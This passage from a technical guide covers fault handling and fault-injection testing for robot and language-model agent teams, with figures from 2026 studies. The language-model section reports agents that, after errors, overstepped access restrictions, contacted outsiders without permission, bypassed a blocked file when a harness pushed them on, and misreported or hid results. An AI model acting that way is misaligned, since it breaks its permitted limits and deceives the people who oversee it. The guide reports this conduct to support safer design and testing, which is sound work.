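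Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and can mark a whole region as having no power. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that cars in such a region no longer need to ask remote staff at dark signals. This removes the queue of requests. But one message can now change how every car in a region behaves, so a wrong message could do more harm than a wrong answer to one car. Waymo should guard that message as carefully as a command. Cars also need a fallback for when the regional message doesn't arrive, such as leaving the traffic lane before they wait.

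### Language-model agents that get no answer

A robot without a fallback usually continues or stops, but a language-model agent may invent something. In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues gave agents ordinary tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a web page, and simulated an error in each. A file might be missing, a page might not load, or the system might refuse permission. Nobody was attacking the agents or trying to mislead them.

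Of 2,000 runs with such an error, 1,297 (64.9 per cent) included unsafe or harmful behaviour of at least medium severity. Agents searched far beyond the task, contacted outsiders without permission, got around access restrictions or misreported their results. They left about half of this behaviour out of their final reports to the user. The 406 successful runs without errors included only one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity, which suggests that the errors were the main cause.

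Every run behind the 64.9 per cent figure contained an error, so it doesn't measure the risk of an ordinary task. The agents also had broad access to the computers they ran on. A language model labelled the behaviour, and its labels agreed with the experts' 96.5 per cent of the time, but a second model agreed with it on whether a run contained any unsafe behaviour in only 82 per cent of cases. The models tested ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.8, and companies have since released newer ones. But more capable models didn't behave more safely in the study, and neither did models set to reason for longer.

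The errors in the study came from tools and surroundings rather than from other agents. We can reasonably expect similar behaviour after a failed message, though, because an agent often receives another agent's answer in the same way as a tool result. If the map service didn't reply, a planner might use an old note from shared memory or look for a way into the cameras. In one run, an agent asked for a data set, received an ordinary web page instead, and reported meaningless findings from it as a success. A planner could likewise treat an error page as a map.

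The designer should therefore specify what an agent does after every kind of failed message, or it will improvise. For the warehouse planner, the rules might be:

| What happens | What the planner does | What software prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The map service doesn't answer | Repeats the same request, at most twice | Endless retries |
| It still doesn't answer | Marks the aisle "unknown" and plans around it | Orders into an "unknown" aisle |
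| The answer has the wrong format | Treats it as no answer | Storing the answer as a map |
| A system refuses access | Reports the refusal to a person and waits | Access through any other route |

Instructions alone may not be enough. In a small trial with Claude Code, an agent stopped when it couldn't reach a file and recorded why. The program around it was set to continue until the agent reached its goal, so it sent the agent back to work, and the agent bypassed the block. The surrounding program has to accept "I could not do this" as a valid way to finish.

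Jha and colleagues also considered ending a run when it takes many more steps than usual, since runs with unsafe behaviour tended to be longer. Their preliminary analysis found that this prevented unsafe behaviour but made the agents much less useful. A specific fallback for each error should preserve more of their usefulness, because an agent can still finish the parts of the task that don't depend on the missing answer, though the study didn't test this.

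### When contact returns

Restoring communication can also be hazardous, because old orders may arrive all at once. Suppose the radio fails for 30 seconds while the planner keeps sending orders to robot B, and the network stores them. When the link recovers, B receives "go to aisle 4", "reverse" and "go to dock 3" within a fraction of a second. Expiry times would catch most of these, but B should also discard every movement order sent before the link recovered. Stored reports can still be useful if B sorts them by when the observations were made.

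The planner may not know whether B carried out its last order, because the break may have blocked either the order or B's reply. The planner should record the result as "unknown", not "failed", and ask B what it did before trying again. If it has to repeat the order, it should reuse the original request number. Robots should also wait a random time before reconnecting, and longer after each failed attempt. Otherwise, 50 robots that lost contact together will all try to reconnect at once and may overload the link again.

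The two sides may also have changed their plans during the break. If B was carrying a pallet to dock 3, the planner might have given the job to robot A. When B reconnects and resumes, both robots head for the same dock. A *lease* prevents this by giving B the job only for a limited time, which each heartbeat extends. If B receives no heartbeat for 60 seconds, it gives up the job by itself. The planner waits somewhat longer than 60 seconds after its last heartbeat to B before reassigning the job, to allow for delays and clock differences.

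In *The performance Impact of Communication Failure in BlocksWorld for Teams*, van den Oever simulated software agents that had to fetch coloured blocks in a fixed order. The simulator removed any block delivered out of order, so agents with outdated beliefs about the next colour could use up the blocks they needed and make the task impossible. Teams did better than a single agent when no messages were lost, but could do worse when some were. As long as some messages were lost, the number lost didn't seem to affect how often agents obstructed each other. Even agents with a fairly reliable link therefore need a way to restore agreement.

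For robot B, this could work as follows:

1. B stays in its safe state and reports its position, its load, the last order it completed and any order it abandoned halfway.
2. The planner corrects its own records. It normally accepts B's account of B itself, and the most recent observation of anything else. If two accounts of an aisle conflict, it marks the aisle "unknown".
3. The planner sends B a complete, numbered copy of the current map. A list of changes would be shorter, but B might have missed an earlier change that the list depends on.
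4. B confirms the map's number, and the planner then issues a new order.

The link may fail again at any step. More acknowledgements can't make both sides certain that they agree, because the last one may always get lost. So the designer has to make each step safe even if the other side never learns that it happened. For example, if B's confirmation of the map gets lost, the planner sends no order and B stays where it is.

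## Test the system by injecting message faults

Even if a designer has planned for lost confirmations and late orders, the finished system may not follow the plan. A tester can check with *fault injection*, which means deliberately dropping, delaying or altering a message in a running system and recording what the agents do.

### Why ordinary tests miss message faults

In an ordinary test, almost every message arrives intact. Suppose the warehouse radio loses one "stop" message in 10,000, and a worker is in the robot's path on one stop in 1,000. If these events are independent, they coincide once in 10 million stops. At 1,000 stops a day, a tester would wait 27 years on average to see both at once. With fault injection, the tester puts a dummy in the aisle, deliberately drops the "stop" message and has a result within a minute.

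Many failures are certain to happen once a rare fault occurs. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) examined 136 failures in 25 widely used computer systems. Each followed a partition, a break that leaves parts of a network unable to reach each other. Most had catastrophic effects, such as lost data. Most were also deterministic, and a tester could have triggered them by cutting off a single machine. In a thesis of the same title, Alquraan (2018) reports that the team built a tool to inject such breaks, tried it on seven popular systems and found 32 failures.

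Testers who inject a fault also know when and where the error began. Wang and colleagues had to work backwards from the symptoms in the 95 failed runs they studied, because none of the faults had been injected. The median error entered 18 per cent of the way through a run, and the median gap before a visible symptom was another 67 per cent of the run.

### The procedure

Suppose the tester wants to know what the planner does when the map service's report on aisle 4 arrives without the note "far end in shadow".

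1. Choose the link and the fault. The table of messages supplies the links, and the lists of delivery faults and faults of meaning supply the faults.
2. Run matched pairs. A clean run and a faulted run start with the same positions, orders and software. Both pass through the same interceptor, a program between sender and receiver, which in the clean run changes nothing.
3. Confirm that the fault arrived, by comparing the message that left the map service with the one that reached the planner.
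4. Trace what the receiver accepted. The planner may reject the report, mark the aisle "not verified" or enter it as clear.
5. Record the outcome, including any order the planner gave and how close a robot came to an obstacle or a person.
6. Note whether anything signalled the failure, such as a rejection, a timeout or an alarm, and when.

The time of the fault matters as much as its type. If a "stop" message is lost while robot B is parked, the tester learns nothing. *LAST-V2X* (2026), a test system for vehicles that exchange messages, therefore triggers each fault at a traffic event instead of a clock time. It can drop or delay messages, shift their time stamps, freeze their contents or move a reported position. It keeps the route, traffic and random seed identical in both runs of a pair.

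How long a fault lasts also matters, because a retry may fix a single fault but be useless when every call has one. AgentChaos, a test tool for language-model agents that Gou Tan and colleagues published in 2026, offers four patterns: one fault, a fault on the first three calls, a 30 per cent chance of a fault on each call, and a fault on every call.

Testers can also draw on past failures. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes altering a correct message from a clean run so that it matches one of the 14 failure modes in MAST, or replaying a failure from an earlier trial. It recommends injecting these faults where one agent delegates to another.

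Step 3 is easy to skip. Of the 16,200 faults that Zhou and colleagues scheduled, 318 never reached their targets, which usually meant that the run had ended early. Counting those runs as cases where the system withstood a fault would have made the systems look more robust than they were.

Step 4 requires separate records of what an agent decided, what it reported and what happened. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) reversed some agents' actions in its games, changing both what the other agents heard and what the game carried out. Coordination dropped sharply, but part of the drop came directly from the reversals, and honest agents' own choices changed much less. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that keeps matching traces of clean and faulted runs, but users still have to compare them by hand.

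The interceptor should also give every altered message a label that the test equipment can see but the agents can't. Otherwise an order left over from a test may reach a working robot.

### 15,882 faults in teams of language models

Zhou and colleagues published the largest test of this kind in October 2026, with more than 29,000 runs. Their 100 tasks covered online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. They built three team structures and ran each with three model configurations: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. They ran each combination of task, structure, model and fault three times.

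In the main experiment, the interceptor either dropped the request to the worker agent or interfered with the evidence the worker passed on by dropping it, delaying it past a deadline, removing part of it, changing its meaning or replacing it with an old message. Of the 15,882 faults the team injected, 89.4 per cent led to a recorded change in what the agents did or accepted, and 80.2 per cent ended in task failure.

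The experimenters put a fault of their choosing in every one of these runs, so the 80.2 per cent failure rate does not predict how often such teams fail in service. They also defined failure strictly. In some tasks, they counted a right answer as a failure if it arrived without the required evidence. That rule is sensible when somebody will act on the answer, but it makes the figure higher than a count of wrong answers would be.

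Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7 per cent were silent, meaning that the run continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Meaning of the evidence changed | 26.3% |
| Old message in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

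An agent waiting for a message can notice that none came, but it has no such cue when a message arrives readable with information missing. In the warehouse, a watchdog timer therefore covers the faults that were already easiest to notice, and the check for required fields needs at least as much testing.

The structure of the team made an enormous difference:

| Structure | How the evidence travels | Task success with faults |
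|---|---|---|
| Flat | From the worker through a verifier to the deciding agent, and also directly to the deciding agent | 53.0% |
| Sequential | From the worker through a verifier to the deciding agent | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | From the worker to a supervisor, which verifies it and decides | 3.2% |

The flat team's advantage came from its second path. When the interceptor lost the evidence on its way to the verifier, the direct path still delivered it, and success was about 66 percentage points higher than in the other two structures. When the evidence was corrupt, the advantage was about 42 points. When the fault occurred before the paths divided, such as a lost request to the worker, the advantage was less than 0.7 points.

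The experiment favoured the flat team in two ways. Five of the six faults in the main experiment struck the evidence after the paths had divided, and the interceptor never touched the direct path. A real fault, such as a crashed network switch, may hit both paths. The 53.0 per cent therefore shows the benefit of an untouched second path, and a designer can't expect it from every flat team.

The second path also did little to reduce silent failures. In matched runs with complete records, 17.6 per cent of sequential runs failed silently, compared with 16.6 per cent of flat runs. The flat team had far fewer failures overall, so more than half of its failures were silent.

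Agents can recover from a lost message without a second path if they can read the information again later. In the administration tasks, agents read tables from a website repeatedly. Of 110 DeepSeek runs in which the interceptor had lost one of those tables, 82 received a table later, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

Changing the model helped much less than changing the structure. Across 1,408 cases that Zhou and colleagues could compare directly, switching models recovered 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of the failures, while switching to the flat structure recovered 19.3 to 27.0 per cent. None of the three models was among the strongest of 2026. A stronger one might detect more gaps, but it couldn't recover the contents of a message that no path had delivered.

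The most damaging fault differed between tasks, so a designer can't rely on a ranking of faults from someone else's system. In flat teams, missing evidence caused every software-repair run to fail, compared with 53.0 per cent of shopping runs. A changed meaning caused only 3.1 per cent of software-repair runs to fail, but 99.6 per cent of shopping runs.

### Which protections worked

Zhou and colleagues then tested two protections in another 1,098 runs. One resent lost messages and suppressed duplicates. The other checked whether evidence was complete and consistent, and fetched it again from the source if it wasn't. Without protection, 106 runs failed. Resending and duplicate suppression repaired 67.9 per cent of these failures, and checking and re-fetching repaired the other 32.1 per cent, with no overlap.

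| Fault | Success without protection | Success with the matching protection |
|---|---|---|
| Message lost or duplicated | 0% | 100% |
| Part of the evidence missing | 55.6% | 100% |
| Evidence about the wrong item | 50.0% | 100% |

The perfect scores all came from one family of tasks. On the forum tasks, checking and re-fetching raised success when evidence was missing from 44.4 to 77.8 per cent, the same rate the team achieved without any fault.

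Re-fetching works only if the fresh copy is sound. In a further test, the researchers let the fault spread to more of the paths and ran each condition 18 times:

| Where the fault struck | Sequential: successes without → with protection | Flat: successes without → with protection |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff of evidence | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| First handoff and re-fetched evidence | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
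| Every path | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In the bottom row, every fresh copy has the same fault, as when a pallet lies outside the camera's view.

Compared with re-fetching every time, re-fetching only after a failed check also saved two network requests per clean run, a reduction of 13 to 15 per cent, without lowering the success rate.

### Other injection studies of 2026

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three existing systems, running each system with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. The faults altered the agents' instructions, their outputs and the routing of their messages. AgentChaos instead alters the replies that agents get from the language model, and *AgentCheck* (2026) alters the replies they get from tools.

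| Study | Systems | Models | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 15 types |
| AgentChaos | 5 | 4 | 65 settings |
| *AgentCheck* | 5 combinations of model and agent program | | 12 types |

Jia and colleagues measured robustness as the share of tasks a system still solved with a fault, out of those it had solved without one:

$$RS_f = \frac{N_{f,\text{success}}}{T_{\text{base}}}$$

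Here $f$ is the type of fault. Duplicated, looping and misdirected messages did little harm in MetaGPT, the only one of the three systems in which the researchers could inject them. MetaGPT is a team of agents that writes software in fixed stages, and its score stayed above 93 per cent because ordinary code filtered those messages out before any agent read them. Faulty plans did much more harm, reducing MetaGPT's score to as little as 44 per cent. Table-Critic, in which one agent criticises answers to questions about tables and another corrects them, stayed above 89 per cent. This suggests that a correction loop helps, but some of the difference may come from the systems' different tasks.

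A single chain was found to collapse when information goes missing, but MetaGPT kept more than 90 per cent of its successes after such faults. Its agents also share a pool of earlier messages, where they can look up what a later message left out, so in effect they have a second path to the information.

The stronger model did better with one fault and worse with another. When the researchers put false statements into MetaGPT's messages, GPT-5 kept 45 per cent of its successes and DeepSeek-V3 kept 23 per cent. When they told Table-Critic's judging agent to trust everything it received and then injected errors, GPT-5 kept only 6 per cent because it followed the bad instruction. DeepSeek-V3 often disregarded the instruction and kept 71 per cent. The second fault was in an agent's instructions rather than in a message, and each task ran only once, but a designer should be wary of any prompt that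 tells one agent to trust everything another sends.

Even a repaired fault can make a task fail. When Jia and colleagues corrupted tool calls, the systems fixed every error they reacted to, but in the worst case only about 61 per cent of those tasks succeeded.

In the AgentChaos tests, the system that worked as a pipeline, MapCoder, was again affected most. Its success rate on a standard set of programming problems fell by 46 to 49 percentage points depending on the model, while the other three multi-agent systems lost between 15 and 24. MapCoder was last with all four models, but the order of the others changed with the model, according to the figures on the project's web page. The page's conclusion that the order was identical with every model is therefore only partly right. Putting faults on every call removed most of the differences between structures, much as Zhou and colleagues found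 when they blocked every path.

The most harmful single fault was truncation, which cut replies to 30 per cent of their length. It was also the hardest to identify afterwards, and was correctly diagnosed in only 4.3 per cent of cases. *AgentCheck* similarly reports that its agents coped with 92 per cent of execution faults, where a tool fails to run properly, but only 48 per cent of data faults, where the tool returns bad information.

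All the studies found that agents handle an obvious failure much better than a plausible message that contains an error, and that a single chain with no other source of information is fragile. Their findings differ on the best structure. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) found that a hierarchical structure was the most resilient, though it injected the errors into the agents' own responses.

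### Count hazards as well as failures

These success rates don't measure safety. A robot that stops because its orders make no sense is counted as a failure even though it hurts nobody, and one that narrowly misses a worker is counted as a success if it then delivers its pallet.

A successful run can also hide false beliefs. In one of Zhou and colleagues' protection tests, every flat run succeeded despite the fault, but in 97.2 per cent of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. The direct path corrected the answer, but the correction would have come too late if the verifier had been a robot acting on what it accepted. *MASIF* (2026) traced how agents absorb local errors like these. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3 per cent of cases, and another agent of equal rank did so in only 1.4 per cent.

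A safety test should therefore start from a hazard. Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a presentation by the engineer Yury Niño, turns each critical unsafe control action from an STPA analysis into a hypothesis with a set-up, a success criterion and a failure state. In one example, a bank customer tells an assistant, "If I save $500 this month, I'll buy that $2,000 laptop." The assistant passes if it treats this as information and fails if it buys the laptop. A warehouse tester could send the planner the message "if dock 3 is busy, we could always clear aisle 7" and check that it doesn't order robots to clear the aisle.

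Another of Niño's examples shows how easily a failure state can leave out the hazard behind the test. The test delays calls to the bank by five seconds, and it fails if the customer sees a timeout and the bank hasn't processed the payment. The hazard is that the assistant may still send the payment after the timeout, so a customer who sees the error may pay twice.

For robot B in aisle 7, a test could look like this:

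| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| Unsafe situation | B reverses towards a worker and no "stop" takes effect |
| Hypothesis | B's rear scanner stops it in time without the planner |
| Set-up | B reverses at 1 metre a second, and a dummy on wheels approaches at 1.5 |
| Fault | The interceptor drops "stop", which the planner sends when the dummy is 5 metres away |
| Hazard | B is moving with the dummy less than 0.5 metres away |
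| False belief | The planner lists B as stationary while B is moving |
| Signal | The planner raises an alarm within a second if B doesn't acknowledge "stop" |

B needs 2.5 metres to stop for somebody approaching at that speed, so suppose its scanner triggers the brakes at 3.5 metres to leave a margin. Three runs might then turn out as follows:

| Run | Task | Smallest gap while B was moving | Hazard |
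|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Finished | 2.5 m | No |
| "Stop" lost | Not finished, because B waited for a new order | 1.0 m | No |
| "Stop" lost, scanner data 0.3 seconds late | Finished after the dummy had passed | 0.25 m | Yes |

The third run would rank above the second by success rate. It also shows why the tester should combine faults, because B's scanner compensates for the lost "stop" message unless the scanner's data also arrive late.

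Testers can learn more from the size of the gap between vehicles than from a count of collisions. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds* (2025) reports the smallest distance between vehicles in 10,000 simulated runs of a platoon whose radio lost 80 per cent of its packets. Under one controller setting, a few runs ended in collisions. Across loss rates from 60 to 90 per cent, safety fell suddenly over a small part of the range. A tester who tries only one loss rate could easily choose one just below such a drop and miss it.

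Collision totals can also hide the harm done by false messages. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), simulated vehicles collided 66 times without false messages. They also collided 66 times with a mixture of false messages, but seven of those collisions were linked to the false information.

The choice of faults is a weakness of every such test. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reduces this weakness by matching the mix of faults to incidents from 1,774 software projects that use MCP. A warehouse could do the same with its own logs. However, a mix based on past incidents contains few of the rare faults that do the most damage, so the tester should add every fault that the hazard analysis links to an injury.

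Tests like these belong in a simulator first, and then in a closed aisle with a dummy.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose B completes 300 trials with a lost "stop" and never creates a hazard. If the true chance of a hazard in each trial is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is no higher than $p$, the tester needs this to be at most 0.05:

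$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The map service, for example, needed 149 detections in a row to support a miss rate of 2 per cent.

| Claimed limit on hazards per injected fault | Trials needed without a hazard |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

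By the same reasoning, a system that succeeds in 18 out of 18 runs, as in the test with spreading faults, could still have a failure rate of up to 15 per cent. If one hazard occurs during the trials, the tester needs about $4.7/p$ trials in all to support the same claim. If the designer changes the system to remove the cause, the count starts again.

These limits apply to each injected fault, not to each hour of work. To convert them, the tester multiplies by how often the fault happens. If the radio loses a "stop" with somebody nearby once in 100 hours, and at most one such loss in 1,000 creates a hazard, the hazard rate is at most

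$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 10^{-5} \text{ an hour}$$

Showing this by ordinary operation would take 300,000 hours without a hazard, or 34 years for one robot. Injecting the faults reduces this to 3,000 trials, or 50 hours at one minute per trial. This reduction depends on a good estimate of how often the radio loses a "stop" message in operation. A limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour would still need 300,000 trials, so for the most critical functions testing can only supplement calculations like those for checksums.

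The trials must also be independent. If B always meets the dummy at the same place with the same load, the tester may learn little more from 3,000 repetitions than from one. This matters especially for faults like the network breaks that Alquraan and colleagues studied, most of which gave the same result every time. The tester should vary the load, the lighting, the dummy's path and the moment of the fault, in roughly the proportions found in real work. Zhou and colleagues handled a similar problem by treating all the runs of one task as a group when calculating margins of error.

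If the language model, the wording of the prompt or the scanner changes, the earlier trials are evidence about a different system. Repeating all 3,000 trials after every change may be impractical, so the tester should keep every test that has produced a hazard and run those first.

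## Choose how many agents to use and how to connect them

Every link between agents adds faults to inject in testing and trials to repeat after each change, so the simplest remedy is to remove the link. If one agent reads the camera image, plans the route and issues the order, there is no handoff between agents that can fail. That agent can still receive a wrong tool result or drop a condition when it summarises its own notes, but there are fewer places where such errors can occur.

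Some work has to be divided between agents. Robots A and B have to be in different aisles, an agent can't independently check its own work, and a planner that can only order moves is safer than one that can also scrap stock. The designer's choice is mostly about how to divide reading, reasoning and planning, which one language model could do alone or several could share.

### When several language-model agents do better than one

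*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, structure and task. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
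| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The financial work was natural to divide because one agent could read company filings while others followed the news and looked at operations. The Minecraft work did not divide naturally. A single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe and moving six blocks. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary, and it used much of its budget on messages.

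Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of the tasks. This rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and terminal work. However, the effect behind it is not statistically significant once the researchers allow for having only six kinds of task. The models they tested date from 2025. If the rule holds, the case for a single agent is now stronger, because newer models solve more tasks alone.

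Later results for large teams are more encouraging. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes ScaleMAS, in which agents post their findings to a shared store and none waits for another. Its performance kept improving up to 128 agents. When the experimenters added an agent that returned only error messages, the group scored about as well as the healthy agents did without it. But that agent posted nothing to the store, and one that posts a plausible falsehood is more dangerous because the others may build on it.

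Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar success with 45 agents that shared a forum while searching 15 software projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately on assigned sections found 21. The group used about four times as much text, and half of the flaws it found were outside those sections. Within the sections, both methods used about the same amount of text per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so running both would have been worthwhile.

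An agent that misses a flaw doesn't mislead the others. Coordination was much harder when Anthropic had agents build a computer game together, because each agent's code depended on the others' code. Older models proposed many conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by leaving each other's files alone. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Instructions that made one agent the chief executive had little effect.

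Dividing the facts needed for a single decision among several agents is particularly risky. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts known to all four supported the wrong option, and the facts supporting the right one were each known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of most models were right in only 17 to 36 per cent of cases, and groups of Mythos 5, the best model, in about 85 per cent.

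A warehouse designer could therefore have 12 agents each count the stock in one of 12 aisles, since a mistake in one count doesn't affect the others. But a single agent should decide whether robot B may reverse, and it should have the camera image, B's position and the list of people on shift.

### How handoff errors add up

If a message passes through $n$ handoffs, each with an error rate $e$, and a check at every handoff catches and repairs a share $c$ of the errors, the chance that it arrives intact is

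$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

If errors are independent and nothing else corrects them, ten handoffs that are each right 98 per cent of the time have about an 82 per cent chance of all being right ($0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$). A check that catches four in five errors at each handoff reduces the error rate from 2 to 0.4 per cent, which raises that chance to about 96 per cent ($0.996^{10} \approx 0.96$).

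| Handoffs | Intact without checks | Intact with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 92.3% |

Cutting the chain from ten handoffs to two leaves about 96 per cent of messages intact, the same as checking all ten handoffs. A single check at the end would in theory do about as well, if it caught four-fifths of the 18 per cent of messages that are damaged. But by then a robot may already have moved because of a wrong report.

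### When errors shrink, grow or look confirmed

In a real chain, a later agent may correct an error, build on it or repeat it until it seems well supported. Kim and colleagues measured some of this by structure:

| Structure | How the agents connect | Tasks solved | Error amplification | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agents | 46.6% | 1.0 | None |
| Independent | Each sends its answer to be joined with the rest | 37.0% | 17.2 | 0% |
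| Decentralised | All discuss with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | All report to an orchestrator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct links | 45.2% | 5.1 | 12.4% |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused, based on the text they produced. It does not mean they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the teams' rate of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The average success rates in the table give a factor of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centrally coordinated ones.

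The independent teams did worst because nothing compared the agents' answers before combining them. Having an orchestrator compare the answers reduced the rate at which agents omitted facts established earlier from 15.8–25.2 per cent to 8.3 per cent. Adding direct links between agents to the orchestrator design made coordination failures about seven times as common and didn't raise the success rate.

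An error can also seem better supported than it is because several agents repeat it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular agent frameworks by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of them, every agent eventually relied on the notice, including the agents assigned to review the work. The error passed from one agent to the next when they were connected in a chain, and spread almost at once when agents shared their messages with everyone.

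Their model explains why repetition matters. If $k$ neighbours hold an error and each has a probability $q$ of passing it on in a round, an agent adopts it with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

The best fit for the team in which everyone talked to everyone was $q = 0.37$. At that value, an agent picks up the error 37 per cent of the time if one neighbour has it and 75 per cent of the time if three do, even if all three got it from the same place. This is the planner's mistake of counting one "clear" three times, made by agents throughout the team.

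Early on, the error grows if $q\rho > r$, where $r$ is the share of agents that drop the error in each round and $\rho$ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its links reinforce each other. If each of $n$ agents hears all the others, $\rho = n - 1$. For four such agents, $q\rho$ is 1.11, well above the fitted $r$ of 0.025, so the error spreads easily. Xie and colleagues treat the condition as a rough guide. In a strictly one-way chain, $\rho$ is zero, so the condition never predicts growth, although the error can still travel from one end to the other.

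Agents were more likely to accept the planted notice than an ordinary mistake because they generally trust their own instructions. A bare false claim inserted as an ordinary message seldom reached the final result, although in one exception it did so in 46.7 per cent of tasks. Designers should therefore worry most about errors in prompts, shared settings and standing orders.

Xie and colleagues also built a filter that splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It releases those that match, blocks those that conflict, and marks the rest as unverified or checks them against a knowledge base. The filter kept inserted falsehoods out of the final result in 89 to 94 per cent of runs, depending on how much it checked. When it could not block claims, the figure fell to 3.1 per cent, close to the 2.2 per cent with no filter. The strictest setting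 used nearly three times as much text per successful run as the fastest. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, and a warehouse would find it hard to maintain one as complete.

### Measure each agent and predict the team

A designer would like to know how far an error will spread before trying every possible fault in the whole system. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, propose a method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). They run each task twice, once with an added error and once without, and a language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs. For agent $v$, they then fit two matrices:

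$$x_v^{\text{in}} = A_v f_v, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} = M_v x_v^{\text{in}}$$

The vector $f_v$ holds the differences that reach the agent from the source and from other agents. $A_v$ describes how these differences combine in the agent's input, and $M_v$ describes how strongly the agent's output responds. Each $x$ has four parts, one each for factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. REPA predicts the effect on the final answer by multiplying the matrices along each path of connections and adding the results.

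To illustrate the method with single numbers instead of matrices, suppose an agent that reads the map passes on 0.9 of an error, a checker 0.4 and the planner 0.8. In a chain, $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.29$ of the error gets through. If the planner also receives the map reader's report directly and gives it full weight, that path adds $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, for a total of about 1.0. The direct path would help if the checker's message got lost, but it also lets a wrong report reach the planner unchecked.

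Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six team structures and three language models, mainly with questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Its predictions ranked the conditions by vulnerability with an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate that ignores the agents in between. It predicted the size of the effect only slightly better than the direct estimate, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 instead of 0.25 to 0.26. REPA also identified a deliberately disabled agent in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for choosing the agent whose output had changed most.

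This makes REPA more useful for comparing designs than for certifying one. It predicts how much a text will change, not the probability of a wrong answer or an accident. The ranking was also much less reliable in some subjects, where the correlation fell to 0.50. Reasonably stable estimates took only about 100 measurements per agent, so a designer could still use REPA to choose which links to test first.

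### Review by a superior or a second path

The evidence on team structure contains an apparent contradiction. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, hierarchical teams coped best with a faulty member. Their performance fell by 5.5 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for flat teams and 23.7 per cent for chains. But when Zhou and colleagues dropped and altered messages, their hierarchical team did as badly as a chain, and the flat team far better than both. The two experiments use the same words for different arrangements:

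| | Faulty-agent study | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | One agent keeps making errors | A message is lost, late or altered |
| "Hierarchical" | A superior sees several agents' answers to the same question | A supervisor sees one worker's evidence |
| "Flat" | Agents talk to each other in both directions | A chain with an extra direct path |
| What protects the team | Comparing answers | Receiving the evidence by another route |

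In one of the faulty-agent study's two hierarchical systems, two agents debate and a judge decides. If one debater is wrong, the judge still has the other's answer. The supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' team had no second answer to compare, so one bad link was enough to make it fail. The flat team withstood a bad link because it had a second path, but that path would transmit a bad worker's errors as accurately as good evidence.

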